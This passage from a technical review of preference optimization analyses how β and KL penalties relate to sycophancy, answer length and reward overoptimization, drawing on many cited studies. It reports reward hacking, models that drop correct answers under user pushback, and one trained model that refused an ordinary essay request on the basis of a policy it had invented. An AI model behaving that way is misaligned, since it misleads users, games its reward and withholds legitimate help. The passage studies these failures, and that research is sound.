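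Each convention captures one of β's two roles. He et al. emphasize how hard a preference pair pushes the model at the start of training, while Lee et al. emphasize where the optimum lies. So "stronger preference optimization" can mean a high β in one paper and a low β in another.

### A β sweep that measured sycophancy

*The Viscosity of Logic* (Pollanen, 2026) also treats a larger β as stronger pressure. Pollanen trained three base models, Mistral-7B, Llama-2-7B and Qwen-1.5-7B, at 13 values of β from 0.0005 to 0.1. Each run took 200 AdamW steps, with four preference pairs per step. Pollanen scored the models on 14 short probes by comparing the log-probabilities per token of a correct and an incorrect answer. A positive score means the model favours the correct answer. Two of the probes test sycophancy, one with a claim that the earth is flat and the other with bad arithmetic.

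In Mistral-7B, the sycophancy score went up and down several times as β increased. It was +1.09 at β = 0.0005, −1.81 at 0.001, +1.56 at 0.002, −0.70 at 0.006, +1.55 at 0.009 and −0.09 at 0.1. A negative score means the model favoured the false claim.

Much of this movement could be noise. Scores from five runs at β = 0.006 that differed only in random seed had a standard deviation of about 0.9, large enough to flip the sign. At β = 0.01, the single run in the sweep scored +1.25, while five runs in a separate experiment with the same β and number of steps averaged −0.75. The two probes also tended to move in opposite directions across the sweep (a correlation of −0.50), so their average doesn't measure a single trait. Llama-2-7B was far more stable, with a standard deviation below 0.02 at β = 0.006.

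The separate experiment tested whether training first at a higher β leaves lasting damage. One group of models trained for 200 steps at β = 0.01. The other trained for 200 steps at β = 0.02 and then 200 more at 0.01. Across five seeds, the second group did worse on every category reported:

| Probe category | β = 0.01 only | β = 0.02, then 0.01 | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | +0.29 | −0.12 | 0.032 |
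| Format | −0.76 | −1.02 | 0.021 |
| Sycophancy | −0.75 | −1.71 | 0.109 |

Pollanen concludes that exposure to a high β causes losses that persist after β is lowered. But the second group trained for twice as long, and no group spent all 400 steps at β = 0.01. The extra training could explain the whole difference. This seems at least as likely as Pollanen's explanation, because under the textbook reading of β, 0.02 is the gentler of the two settings with AdamW. The sycophancy result is also not statistically significant, although it is in the same direction as the other two results.

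Pollanen did not report the KL divergence of any of these models, so the sweep can't show whether sycophancy changed because a model moved farther, because it moved in a different direction, or because of the seed. The sweep does give a good reason not to use the preference margin as a measure of success, because in Llama-2-7B, models with larger margins did worse on the logic probes (a correlation of −0.91).

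### A limit on distance is a weak limit on any one trait

RLHF has an explicit KL penalty, so its coefficient is easier to interpret. At the exact optimum, raising the coefficient never increases the KL divergence. Some developers adjust the coefficient during training to keep the divergence near a target, which controls how far the model moves more directly than a fixed coefficient.

Even perfect control of the distance would allow large side effects. If a model agrees with a false claim 30% of the time, making it agree every time, with no other change to its answers, requires a KL divergence of $\log(1/0.3)$, or about 1.2, per answer. If it starts at 1% agreement, the divergence is 4.6. In Kruzhilov's HelpSteer3 sweep, the divergence reached 1.0 per token, or 100 for a 100-token answer. A limit that ruled out the change from 30% would have to be below 1.2 per answer, while even best-of-16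 sampling has a divergence of 1.8.

The KL penalty limits good changes as well as bad ones. In the previous section's worked example, raising the KL coefficient from 0.25 to 1 lowers the tilt strength from 4 to 1. Agreement then drops from 76% to 41% on prompts that tilt towards it, but rises from 5% to 21% on prompts that tilt against it.

*Wrong the Same Way* (2026) trained models with a reward that some wrong answers could also earn. In one setting, training without a KL penalty made this kind of cheating rarer than in the base model. Adding one with a coefficient of 0.3 raised cheating back to the base model's level and cut accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%.

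### When a small KL divergence offers no protection

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that a KL penalty can fail completely if the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of a huge error falls more slowly than any exponential. A model can then earn an arbitrarily high average reward with almost no KL divergence, without giving better answers than before.

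For example, suppose the probability of an error above $t$ is $t^{-3}$. Giving 1% of the probability to answers with errors above 1,000 raises the average reward by at least 10 and produces a KL divergence of about 0.15. Giving 0.01% to answers with errors above 100,000 also raises the average reward by at least 10, but the KL divergence is about 0.0024. If the errors instead followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, the first change would produce a KL divergence of about 5,000.

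The same paper has a more optimistic result for light-tailed errors. If these errors are independent of an answer's true quality, and quality has no upper limit, weakening the penalty keeps improving the optimal model. Real reward models seem to have light-tailed errors. Scores from Starling 7B, an open reward model, were roughly normal over 16,000 answers from a Llama chat model. The authors also searched for inputs with unusually high scores, but the best one was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of 13.4 and raise the average reward by only about 0.02.

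The independence assumption is harder to defend, as Kwa and colleagues acknowledge. It fails for sycophancy because a reward model that overrates agreement with false claims makes its largest errors on inaccurate answers. Such errors can cause harm without being heavy-tailed. In the worked example, a constant reward gap raised agreement at a KL divergence of only 0.03.

### Experiments with KL penalties

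Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, tested whether a KL penalty prevents reward hacking, in which a model's score rises while its answers get worse. They treated gpt-oss-120b, a large open model, as the true judge of quality and trained smaller judges to imitate it. They then trained Llama-3.1-8B on rewards from one of the smaller judges, with KL coefficients of 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. Reward hacking, as measured by gpt-oss-120b, was similar at every setting. Even 0.1 may have been too weak, since the coefficient's effect depends on the scale of the rewards.

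Other models in this study were trained with no KL penalty against judges that reason before scoring, and they learned an extreme form of over-refusal. One model, when asked for a 350-word essay on habits that lead to success, refused, cited a policy it had made up and added a note that the refusal was correct. The true judge gave such answers high scores. The sweep of KL coefficients did not include these judges, so it's unclear whether a penalty would have helped.

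*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports that a KL penalty worked reasonably well when its coefficient was tuned for each model size, whereas training without any regularization usually improved only modestly on the SFT model. Penalizing large gradients instead worked better than the KL penalty, especially with weaker reward models.

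A larger coefficient can also make training less stable. In *Few-Shot Vision-Language Reasoning for Satellite Imagery via Verifiable Rewards* (2025), a model trained with a coefficient of 0.04 produced long, often nonsensical answers for about 200 steps, while one trained at 0.001 did not. This was a single comparison on image tasks.

The mixed results make sense if the KL penalty only limits the damage a faulty reward can do. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls the KL penalty a "last-resort hedge" for this reason and recommends correcting the reward itself. The agreement penalty that Shapira and colleagues derived is one such correction for sycophancy.

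### How to read a β sweep

A plot of a side effect against β can be misleading even when the measurements are accurate. In Kruzhilov's SGD sweep, KL divergence was almost the same at β = 0.002 and β = 0.005 (0.83 and 0.84 per token) and peaked near β = 0.003. If sycophancy rose steadily with KL divergence, a plot against β would show it peaking there too. A reader might conclude that moderate values of β are especially harmful, when the sycophancy was higher because the model had moved farthest in those runs.

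A sweep should therefore report each run's β and the KL divergence it reached, measured on the same prompts for every run. It should also give the optimizer, learning rate and number of steps, because changing these can lead to very different distances at the same β. Lee and colleagues come close to this by training DPO variants at several values of β and comparing how much win rate each variant gains for a given KL divergence.

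Two runs that reach the same KL divergence can differ in sycophancy, since they may have moved in different directions. Running several seeds at each β would help show whether such a difference is real. Pollanen's results for Mistral-7B suggest that one run per setting is too few.

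## Do answers get longer as the update grows?

Preference optimization often makes answers longer, and in one closely tracked DPO run they kept getting longer after quality had stopped improving. However, several recent models wrote shorter answers after DPO than before it. The length gap in the preference data, the form of the loss and the starting model's existing behavior all affect answer length.

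### Quality first rises and then falls

The idea that too much optimization does harm comes from research on overall quality. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when a language model is optimized against an imperfect reward model. They used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges, because collecting enough human judgements would have been expensive. They trained smaller proxy reward models on the gold model's labels for 100,000 pairs of answers. They then optimized language models against a proxy, by reinforcement learning or best-of-N sampling, and tracked the scores from both the proxy and the gold model.

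The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell. Aouad and colleagues define overoptimization as this second phase, in which raising the proxy reward lowers the true reward. With $d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, two simple formulas fit the gold score $R$, measured relative to the starting model:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d)=d\,(a-c\,d),\qquad R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d)=d\,(a-c\log d).$$

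The constants $a$ and $c$ differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy's size and training data. By these formulas, the gold score returns to its starting value at 4 times the KL divergence at which it peaks for best-of-N, and at about 7.4 times for reinforcement learning. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000, then confirmed it with an experiment up to N = 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula can't hold very close to the starting model, because its slope approaches infinity there.

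Independent, normally distributed errors in the proxy would only slow the improvement in answer quality. A decline requires another kind of error, which could be a reward model overrating long answers. Extra length might improve answers at first and then add only padding, while the proxy score keeps rising.

The KL penalty made no measurable difference to the gold score at a given KL divergence. It only kept the model closer to its starting point, much as ending training early would. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may be sensitive to their training settings.

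### DPO follows a similar curve

DPO can overoptimize even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested DPO and two related losses, IPO and SLiC. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using seven values of β. They had GPT-4 compare each model's summaries with those in the dataset and used the win rate in place of the gold score.

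Win rates rose and then fell as KL divergence increased, although the largest model showed little or no decline under IPO. Runs that moved far from the reference model often peaked after only a quarter of the training data. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted the win rates well, but a quadratic in $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$ fitted them about equally well, so these experiments don't establish the exact shape of the curve.

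DPO can go wrong even without a reward model, as a small example shows. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, and the dataset contains one pair that prefers the first answer to the second and another that prefers the second to the first. The loss is lowest whenever the model gives these two answers equal probability. It can give each 50%, or it can give almost all the probability to the third answer, which no rater has seen. Real datasets cover a tiny share of possible answers, so a model trained with DPO can similarly favour unseen ones, including answers much longer than any in the data.

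### A small gap in the data, a large change in length

Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, found that DPO can do exactly this. They trained Pythia 2.8B on two sets of human preferences, one of dialogues (HH) and one of Reddit summaries (TL;DR). Preferred answers in both sets were only slightly longer than rejected ones:

| Dataset | Mean length of preferred answers | Mean length of rejected answers | Gap |
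|---|---|---|---|
| HH | 79.6 tokens | 75.7 tokens | 5% |
| TL;DR | 37.9 tokens | 35.2 tokens | 8% |

After DPO, the models' answers were about twice as long on average, and many were far longer than the typical preferred or rejected answer in the data. Models trained with a smaller β wrote longer answers.

The extra text can add little useful information. In one example, a user asks whether anyone can drive a rented moving truck. The SFT model answers "No." The DPO model starts with "Well yes and no", suggests buying a driver's manual on Amazon, then discusses the environment and plastic packaging.

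Because β doesn't reliably indicate how far a model has moved from the SFT model, the paper's most useful evidence is a single DPO run on HH, tracked over two passes through the data. Within the first 10% of the first pass, answers became almost twice as long as the SFT model's, and the win rate peaked. Length and KL divergence then kept rising, but the win rate did not improve. This is unusually direct evidence that verbosity can grow with the size of the update, although it comes from one small model on one dataset.

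The average gap in the data seems too small to explain the doubling. Park and colleagues looked for an explanation in DPO's implicit reward, which is β times the log-ratio of the trained model's probability to the reference model's. This reward had little or no correlation with length on answers from the dataset, but length explained 30% to 46% of its variance on answers the trained models wrote. A developer who checked only the preference data for a length bias could miss this relationship.

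The average answer grew by only 9%, rather than doubling, when Park and colleagues trained Phi-2, a different small model, on the UltraFeedback dataset.

### What a length penalty changes

Park and colleagues' remedy is to subtract $\kappa$ from an answer's reward for every token. (The paper calls this coefficient α.) Repeating the derivation of DPO with this reward gives length-regularized DPO, or R-DPO:

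$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{R-DPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(\beta\,[\,g(x,y_w)-g(x,y_l)\,]+\kappa\,(|y_w|-|y_l|)\Big)\Big].$$

Here $g$ is the log-ratio for a whole answer, and $|y|$ is its length in tokens. The plus sign penalizes length because the added term accounts for part of the preference when the preferred answer is longer, so the model learns less from that pair. With $\kappa=0.01$, the loss initially scales a pair's gradient by 0.27β if the preferred answer is 100 tokens longer, and by 0.73β if it is 100 tokens shorter. Ordinary DPO starts at 0.5β in both cases.

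With the penalty, answers in the HH run grew little or not at all early in training, and the win rate improved throughout. By the end, the win rate was higher than with ordinary DPO, the answers were almost half as long, and the KL divergence was less than 40% as large. The shorter answers weren't always sound. An R-DPO model's answer about the moving truck included the claim that renting one requires 2.5 years of driving experience.

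Across runs with different settings, length and KL divergence from the reference model were only weakly correlated. R-DPO models trained at the two smaller values of β wrote answers about as long as those from ordinary DPO at β = 0.5, but had higher KL divergences and win rates. A model can therefore diverge far from its reference without writing much longer answers.

Later results with R-DPO vary a lot. *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation* (2025) reports that R-DPO shortened answers by only 6% in repeated rounds of DPO. *BA-DPO* (2026) reports that R-DPO removed 77% to 89% of the length that DPO had added, and that the trained models then favoured the shorter answer in pairs that differed in length. The right value of $\kappa$ seems to depend on the dataset, and too high a value replaces a bias towards longer answers with a bias towards shorter ones.

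Controlling length doesn't solve overoptimization. Rafailov and colleagues added a length penalty to their 2.8-billion-parameter runs, and the win rate still rose and then fell as KL divergence grew. At low KL divergences, the penalized model did worse than the model trained without the penalty. Length is therefore only one of the features that DPO can exploit.

### Why smaller models relied more on length

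If length bias simply grew with the size of the update, length should matter most in the models that had moved farthest. Rafailov and colleagues found the opposite by one measure. For each model and checkpoint, they sampled answers to new prompts and fitted

$$\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}=\gamma\,|y|+\text{error}.$$

They then calculated $R^2$, the share of the variation in the log-ratio that length explains. It was higher for models with tighter KL budgets, and much higher for the 1-billion-parameter model than for the two larger ones.

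They suggest that a model with limited capacity learns easily detected features, such as length, before harder ones, such as accuracy and relevance. A small network or a constraint that keeps the model close to its reference can limit capacity. Park and colleagues' run on HH fits this account, since most of the increase in length came very early and the model learned little else that raised its win rate.

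The results don't contradict each other, because $R^2$ measures how heavily a model relies on length compared with everything else it has learned, not how long its answers are. Suppose length accounts for 4 of the log-ratio's variance of 8 after a small update, and 9 of 45 after a large one. The effect of length has grown, but its share of the variance has dropped from 50% to 20%. With the same $\gamma$, $R^2$ can also be higher for a model whose sampled answers vary more in length.

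The effect of model size on overoptimization also differs between studies. Gao and colleagues found that language models with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters reached their best gold scores at almost the same KL divergence, whereas Rafailov and colleagues' smallest model began to overoptimize almost immediately. One likely reason is that Gao and colleagues used the same size of reward model for both language models. In DPO, the language model also supplies the implicit reward, so a smaller model has a weaker reward too.

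Even if the capacity hypothesis is right, DPO can still make large models give longer answers. *BA-DPO* found that it lengthened answers at both 0.5 and 8 billion parameters. The evidence for the hypothesis also comes mainly from summarization experiments with one family of fairly small models, and neither paper directly tests whether a model learns to write longer answers before it learns to write better ones.

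### Dividing by length

*Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* (2024) explains that the ordinary DPO loss can favour long answers because an answer's log-ratio is a sum over its tokens. If training makes every token 1% more likely, the log-ratio rises by about 3 for a preferred answer of 300 tokens and by about 1 for a rejected answer of 100. The margin between them grows by about 2, although the model has learned nothing about which answer is better. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) likewise argues that pairs with large length gaps have an outsized influence on training and can crowd out other preferences.

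Length-normalized DPO uses the average per token instead:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{LN-DPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\left[\frac{g(x,y_w)}{|y_w|}-\frac{g(x,y_l)}{|y_l|}\right]\right)\right].$$

In the example above, both averages rise by the same amount, so the margin doesn't change. *Limite 1B* (2026), a technical report on a small language model, uses this loss for that reason. But normalization removes only the mechanical advantage, so the model can still learn to write longer answers if raters prefer them.

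*A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with \*PO* (Ahrabian, Lin and colleagues, 2024) tracked both length and KL divergence while varying β, the learning rate and the number of passes through the data. They trained Phi-3 Medium with DPO, LN-DPO and SimPO, a variant that averages over tokens but has no reference model. The table compares the best run of each method, as scored by a separate reward model.

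| Method | Mean length | KL divergence | Change in mean score from DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 120 tokens | 55 | – |
| LN-DPO | 101 tokens | 41 | +0.3% |
| SimPO | 92 tokens | 44 | +2.7% |

SimPO and LN-DPO, the two length-normalized methods, both produced shorter answers and stayed closer to the SFT model without losing quality. But SimPO produced the shortest answers even though LN-DPO had the lowest KL divergence from the SFT model, so distance alone doesn't determine length.

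The comparison becomes less clear when Ahrabian and colleagues include weaker runs. In the best 10% of settings, DPO had the lowest KL divergence, partly because many of its runs had hardly learned anything beyond the SFT model. In the best 25%, LN-DPO produced more of the very long answers than DPO did. The researchers also cut off all answers at 256 tokens, so they couldn't have seen the most extreme growth.

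### Recent models get both longer and shorter

Some large training pipelines have since added length normalization and tighter control of the data. *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on an open model family, compared DPO, SimPO and length-normalized DPO, and only the last improved on the starting checkpoint overall.

*Olmo 3* also addressed length in the data. Large models tend to write more than small ones. In a fifth of the pairs that compared a large model's answer with a small one's, the preferred answer was at least 564 tokens longer. For pairs judged by a GPT model, the figure was 538 tokens. For chat and multi-turn conversations, *Olmo 3* kept only pairs whose answers differed by at most 100 tokens. It allowed larger gaps elsewhere because longer answers help with reasoning tasks.

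This filtering substantially shortened the model's answers. Its mathematics scores dropped at first, but the more concise model did better after the later reinforcement learning stage, and its training was more stable. The developers suggest that a concise model makes better use of a fixed limit on answer length.

Balancing average lengths may not be enough to keep answers from getting longer. *Diverse, not Short* (2025) reports DPO runs in which the trained model wrote more even though preferred and rejected answers had comparable lengths. The paper suggests that too many pairs contained two long answers. The source of the labels also matters. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025), a model trained on GPT-4o's preferences wrote answers about 200 characters longer than one trained to prefer the larger model's answer.

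In other measurements, answer length changed in both directions. *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (2026) describes a corporate assistant whose answers grew by about half after DPO. *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (2026) reports shorter answers from two starting models, as does *AdaDPO* (Chen, Ciobanu and colleagues, 2026). Lengths in the table are comparable only within a row.

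| Source and starting model | Length before DPO | Length after DPO | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| *From Production Traffic to Post-Training*, SFT model | 1,388 | 2,064 | +49% |
| Park and colleagues, Phi-2 after SFT | 252 | 276 | +9% |
| *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention*, instruction-tuned model | 580 | 533 | −8% |
| Chen and colleagues, Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 589 | 525 | −11% |
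| *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention*, SFT model | 1,254 | 921 | −27% |

Before DPO, the last model gave long-winded answers and won only 10% of its comparisons with GPT-4. Afterwards, its answers were much shorter and it won 39%. This fits the idealized theory, in which answers get longer only if a model's own longer answers tend to earn more reward than its shorter ones. If a model already rambles, its shorter answers may earn more. Chen and colleagues' result comes from the best of 16 training settings, so it doesn't show how length changed in a typical run.

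None of these before-and-after comparisons tests a larger update. The corporate assistant comes closest, because its developers later replaced DPO with reinforcement learning. Without length and KL regularization, the model learned to write long answers because its reward model scored them higher. With a length penalty and a stronger KL penalty, answers averaged 1,220 tokens, fewer than before preference optimization. The developers changed both penalties at once, so it's unclear how much the KL penalty contributed.

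### How judges can hide verbosity

Most of these studies measure quality with a language model as the judge, and such judges tend to score longer answers higher. If extra length raises the win rate, a developer can mistake verbosity for an improvement. Quality may also seem to peak later than it does, because the added text keeps raising the judge's scores.

In the *BA-DPO* experiments, the judge's scores for the 8-billion-parameter models rose with answer length, from 4.9 points for the reference model to 6.7 for the model with the longest answers. The paper's own method scored 6.1 against 6.5 for DPO, but *BA-DPO* acknowledges that it can't separate this difference from the effect of its method's shorter answers.

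Judges don't reward every kind of length, however. Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, asked GPT-4 to compare different versions of its own answers. Pasting the same answer three times lowered its win rate below 50%, as did filling an answer with broad, unrelated details. Answers that covered more relevant points beat the originals, which beat concise versions. This suggests the bias is mainly towards thoroughness. But a user who wants only the capital of Australia may still find a thorough, relevant answer verbose.

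Hu and colleagues corrected for length by comparing each answer with a reference answer of similar length. They tested Tülu 2 models with and without DPO at 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. DPO still improved the win rate, but by less than in the standard comparison, so part of the apparent gain came from length.

*SP2DPO* explains that the length-controlled win rate instead uses a logistic regression with the length difference set to zero. By this measure, the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model improved from 21.8% to 43.3% at the DPO stage, so longer answers are unlikely to explain its gain. But the correction can undervalue answers that are longer for a good reason, such as a full mathematical derivation.

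Park and colleagues used GPT-4 as the judge without correcting for length, which probably favoured ordinary DPO. Ordinary DPO's early peak in win rate may have come partly from longer answers rather than better ones. But the length-penalized model ended with the higher win rate despite writing about half as much, so the judge's bias probably made that model's advantage look smaller than it was.

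## Does sycophancy increase with more preference optimization?

More preference optimization can increase sycophancy. In the clearest experiment so far, a model trained on more pairs from one preference dataset abandoned correct answers more often. But reversing that dataset's labels nearly eliminated this behaviour, and preference optimization made another model abandon correct answers less often.

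Early evidence was also mixed. Perez, Ringer and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, tested whether models agree with opinions the user has stated. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, report that the large pretrained models in that study already agreed, and that RLHF neither added to this nor removed it. A year later, Sharma and colleagues measured several kinds of sycophancy during RLHF training and best-of-N sampling, and only some increased. Shapira and colleagues call the evidence from this period mostly observational, because it doesn't isolate what caused an increase.

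In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI partly blamed a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had weakened the reward that limited sycophancy. The incident suggests that changing the reward can make a widely used assistant more sycophantic, but it is little evidence of what more training on the old reward would have done.

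### A flip rate that more than doubled

Blank and colleagues took the questions for their flip test from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark covering 57 subjects. After each challenge, the model must reply with a single letter. None of the 11 challenges behind the main flip rate names another option, but the researchers also tried six that name a wrong one. They tested three released checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model:

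| Checkpoint | Flip rate, no option named | Flip rate, wrong option named |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 12.5% | 97.5% |
| After DPO | 31.6% | 96.7% |
| After reinforcement learning | 33.0% | 94.5% |

DPO more than doubled the flip rate when the user named no alternative answer, and the later reinforcement learning hardly changed it. When the user named a wrong option, the SFT checkpoint already flipped almost every time, so the rate had little room to rise.

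The increase varied widely among the 11 challenges. After DPO, the flip rate for one challenge rose from 10.3% to 59.5%, while for another it rose only from 16.0% to 22.1%. A third challenge never changed an answer at either checkpoint. A study that used just one of them could have reported an increase of 49 percentage points or none at all. The third challenge's result also suggests that a second turn alone doesn't make these models flip.

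The questions were fairly easy, since they came from the 7.3% of the MMLU test set that all 49 models in the study answered correctly. The flip rates may not carry over to harder questions.

### More pairs led to more flips

Nearly all of Olmo 3's preference data comes from two sources of about 125,000 pairs each. In one, Qwen3-32B wrote every chosen answer and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B wrote every rejected one. In the other, GPT-4.1 picked better and worse answers from those written by a pool of 23 models. Blank and colleagues trained the SFT checkpoint on each source separately and found that the GPT-judged pairs raised the flip rate to 21.1%, while the Qwen pairs raised it to 38.1% (the paper's main text gives 35%).

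They then trained on random subsets of the Qwen pairs:

| Number of pairs | Flip rate |
|---|---|
| 0 (SFT checkpoint) | 12.5% |
| 10,000 | 14.3% |
| 20,000 | 17.9% |
| 50,000 | 27.3% |
| 75,000 | 31.1% |
| 100,000 | 33.0% |
| About 125,000 (all) | 38.1% |

The flip rate rose with each increase in subset size. At 75,000 pairs, it roughly matched the official DPO checkpoint's rate. Growth slowed between 75,000 and 100,000 pairs, and the full set then added another 5 points. The exact shape of the trend is uncertain because the table shows only one run per size, and the published margins of about 1 point cover variation between questions, not between training runs.

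This is good evidence that sycophancy can grow with the amount of preference optimization, at least in this model and on this dataset. Each run passed through its data once, so runs with more pairs also had more training steps, ranging from about 80 to 980 at 128 pairs per step. It is therefore unclear whether the extra flips came from the additional steps or from more varied pairs. Training for different numbers of steps on the same 10,000 pairs would help separate the two explanations.

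Blank and colleagues infer that a developer could remove more than 70% of Olmo 3's preference data without affecting sycophancy. That follows only if the remaining 75,000 pairs all come from the Qwen source, which has the stronger effect. A random sample of 75,000 pairs from the whole dataset would probably cause fewer flips.

### The teachers determine the direction

The flip rate fell to 0.6% in the model trained on the Qwen pairs with reversed labels, which used the same prompts, answers and number of training steps as the model trained on the original labels. A large update therefore doesn't raise sycophancy by itself. The reversed-label model's MMLU accuracy also fell, from 56.3% to 39.3%, partly because it learned a wordy style from the small Qwen model and often ran out of space before giving an answer.

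Blank and colleagues explain the direction with DPO's implicit reward. If one model $C$ writes every chosen answer and another model $R$ writes every rejected one, the reward that best explains the labels is

$$\log\frac{p_C(y\mid x)}{p_R(y\mid x)}.$$

The log-ratio is high for answers that the chosen teacher $C$ is more likely to give than the rejected teacher $R$. For flips, the researchers approximate it by $\log(s_C/s_R)$, where $s_C$ and $s_R$ are the teachers' flip rates. Qwen3-32B ($C$) flips 13.6% of the time and Qwen3-0.6B ($R$) only 0.6%, so the log-ratio is about 3.1. The student trained on their answers flipped 38.1% of the time, almost three times as often as Qwen3-32B. A chosen teacher with a fairly low flip rate can therefore produce a very sycophantic student if the rejected teacher's rate is much lower.

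Across 16 pairs of teachers from the Qwen3, Olmo 2 and Llama 3 families, the log-ratio predicted the student's flip rate with $R^2=0.76$, but much of this fit comes from the six pairs that include Qwen3-0.6B, whose flip rate is exceptionally low. Among the other ten, $R^2$ is only about 0.2.

The difference in ability between the teachers may also matter. Choosing Qwen3-14B's answers over Qwen3-4B's raised the student's flip rate to 24.5%, even though the larger teacher flips slightly less often (5.3% against 6.7%). Choosing the smaller teacher's answers instead lowered it to 6.6%. Here the student's flip rate followed the teachers' size, not their sycophancy. With Olmo 2 teachers it followed their sycophancy instead, so neither factor alone explains both cases. The 32-billion-parameter model flips less than the 7-billion one (27.1% against 46.4%), and choosing its answers left the student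 at 11.9%, while choosing the smaller model's raised the rate to 17.9%.

Experiments with Tülu 3 8B confirm that the data matters. Its official DPO stage used GPT-judged pairs and lowered the flip rate from 11.4% to 7.0%. Blank and colleagues kept the same prompts but replaced the answers with ones from Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-0.6B. DPO on these pairs raised the flip rate to 27.0%.

### Learning from rejected answers makes the effect larger

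To test whether the rise is specific to DPO, Blank and colleagues trained the Olmo 3 SFT checkpoint on the full preference dataset with six other objectives that learn from both preferred and rejected answers. They also trained the checkpoint with ordinary SFT on the preferred answers alone.

| Training method | Flip rate | Second replies with no readable answer |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on chosen answers | 21.3% | 0.0% |
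| DPO (official checkpoint) | 31.6% | 6.1% |
| APO-Zero | 32.4% | 10.7% |
| KTO | 33.6% | 13.9% |
| SimPO | 39.2% | 7.4% |
| IPO | 42.4% | 27.2% |
| ORPO | 44.1% | 0.1% |
| APO-Down | 44.5% | 48.9% |

Every objective that used rejected answers raised the flip rate at least as much as DPO did. The figures for IPO and APO-Down are less reliable because the flip rate excludes replies with no readable answer, and these two models gave many of them. ORPO did not, but its learning rate was eight times that of DPO, which may explain some of the difference between the two.

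SFT on the chosen answers increased sycophancy less than half as much as DPO did, despite a learning rate five times as high. This suggests that the model learns much of its sycophancy from the contrast between the teachers. Imitating Qwen3-32B and the other chosen models still increased it somewhat, so the contrast isn't the only cause.

### Low-β runs that were less sycophantic

One result seems to contradict the idea that stronger optimization increases sycophancy. Blank and colleagues trained 24 models, each on 25,000 Qwen pairs, with settings they call aggressive (a low β and a high learning rate). They trained two more models on the same number of pairs with Olmo 3's standard settings, and both flipped more often than any of the 24.

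| Setting | Aggressive runs | Standard runs |
|---|---|---|
| β | 0.04 to 1.0 | 5.0, with length normalization |
| Learning rate | $6\times10^{-5}$ to $4\times10^{-4}$ | $10^{-6}$ |
| Passes through the data | 8 | 1 |
| Part of each answer used | First 20 tokens | Whole answer |
| Weights trained | A small added set (LoRA) | All |

So many settings differ that the comparison is weak evidence about β. Cutting the answers to 20 tokens may matter most, because it removes most of the text in which the two teachers differ. The β values also aren't comparable, because with length normalization the standard β of 5 works like about 0.01 on a 500-token answer. The supposedly low values are therefore higher than the standard one.

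As with Pollanen's β sweep, there are no KL divergences to show which models moved farther from the reference model. The aggressive runs could have moved far from it in ways that have little to do with flipping.

### Filtering the data did not help

Blank and colleagues found almost no bad examples in Olmo 3's preference data that might have caused the increase. Only 4% of the data is multi-turn conversations. The user corrects a fact in just 11 of these, and the chosen answer does not give in to a mistaken user in any of the 11. If a few bad examples had caused the increase, a developer could have removed them and kept the rest of the training.

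The data doesn't reward agreement with false beliefs in general either. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 rated how far each answer endorsed the user's view. In pairs where exactly one answer endorsed the user's belief, that answer was the chosen one 10.6% of the time when the belief was false and 87.3% when it was true. The reward tilt that Shapira and colleagues describe therefore seems to point away from agreement with false claims, yet the trained model flipped more often.

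The researchers then tried to use the model's internal activations to find the responsible preference pairs. They computed how DPO had changed the activations on the flip test and ranked pairs by how closely the difference between their chosen and rejected answers matched that change. In earlier work, removing the 30,000 top-ranked pairs had reduced a different unwanted behaviour by 63%, but here removing as many as 60,000 did not reduce flipping. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) describes a similar attempt with another probe, in which removing 30,000 pairs reduced sycophancy only slightly.

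Another method scores each pair by how much an instruction to yield to social pressure favours the chosen answer over the rejected one. Under the standard settings, training on the 25,000 highest-scoring pairs produced no more flips than training on 25,000 random ones. The method worked on an older preference dataset, Tülu 2.5, so it probably failed here because of something about the Olmo 3 data.

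All this suggests that the signal is spread thinly across the dataset, which fits the steady growth in flips with more pairs. Blank and colleagues recommend using chosen and rejected answers from models with similar flip rates. That may not be enough, since the teachers Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-4B had similar rates and the student's flip rate still roughly doubled.

### Three kinds of sycophancy in three models

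Yang and colleagues argue that preference optimization isn't the main cause of sycophancy. The table gives their scores for all three models before and after the preference stage.

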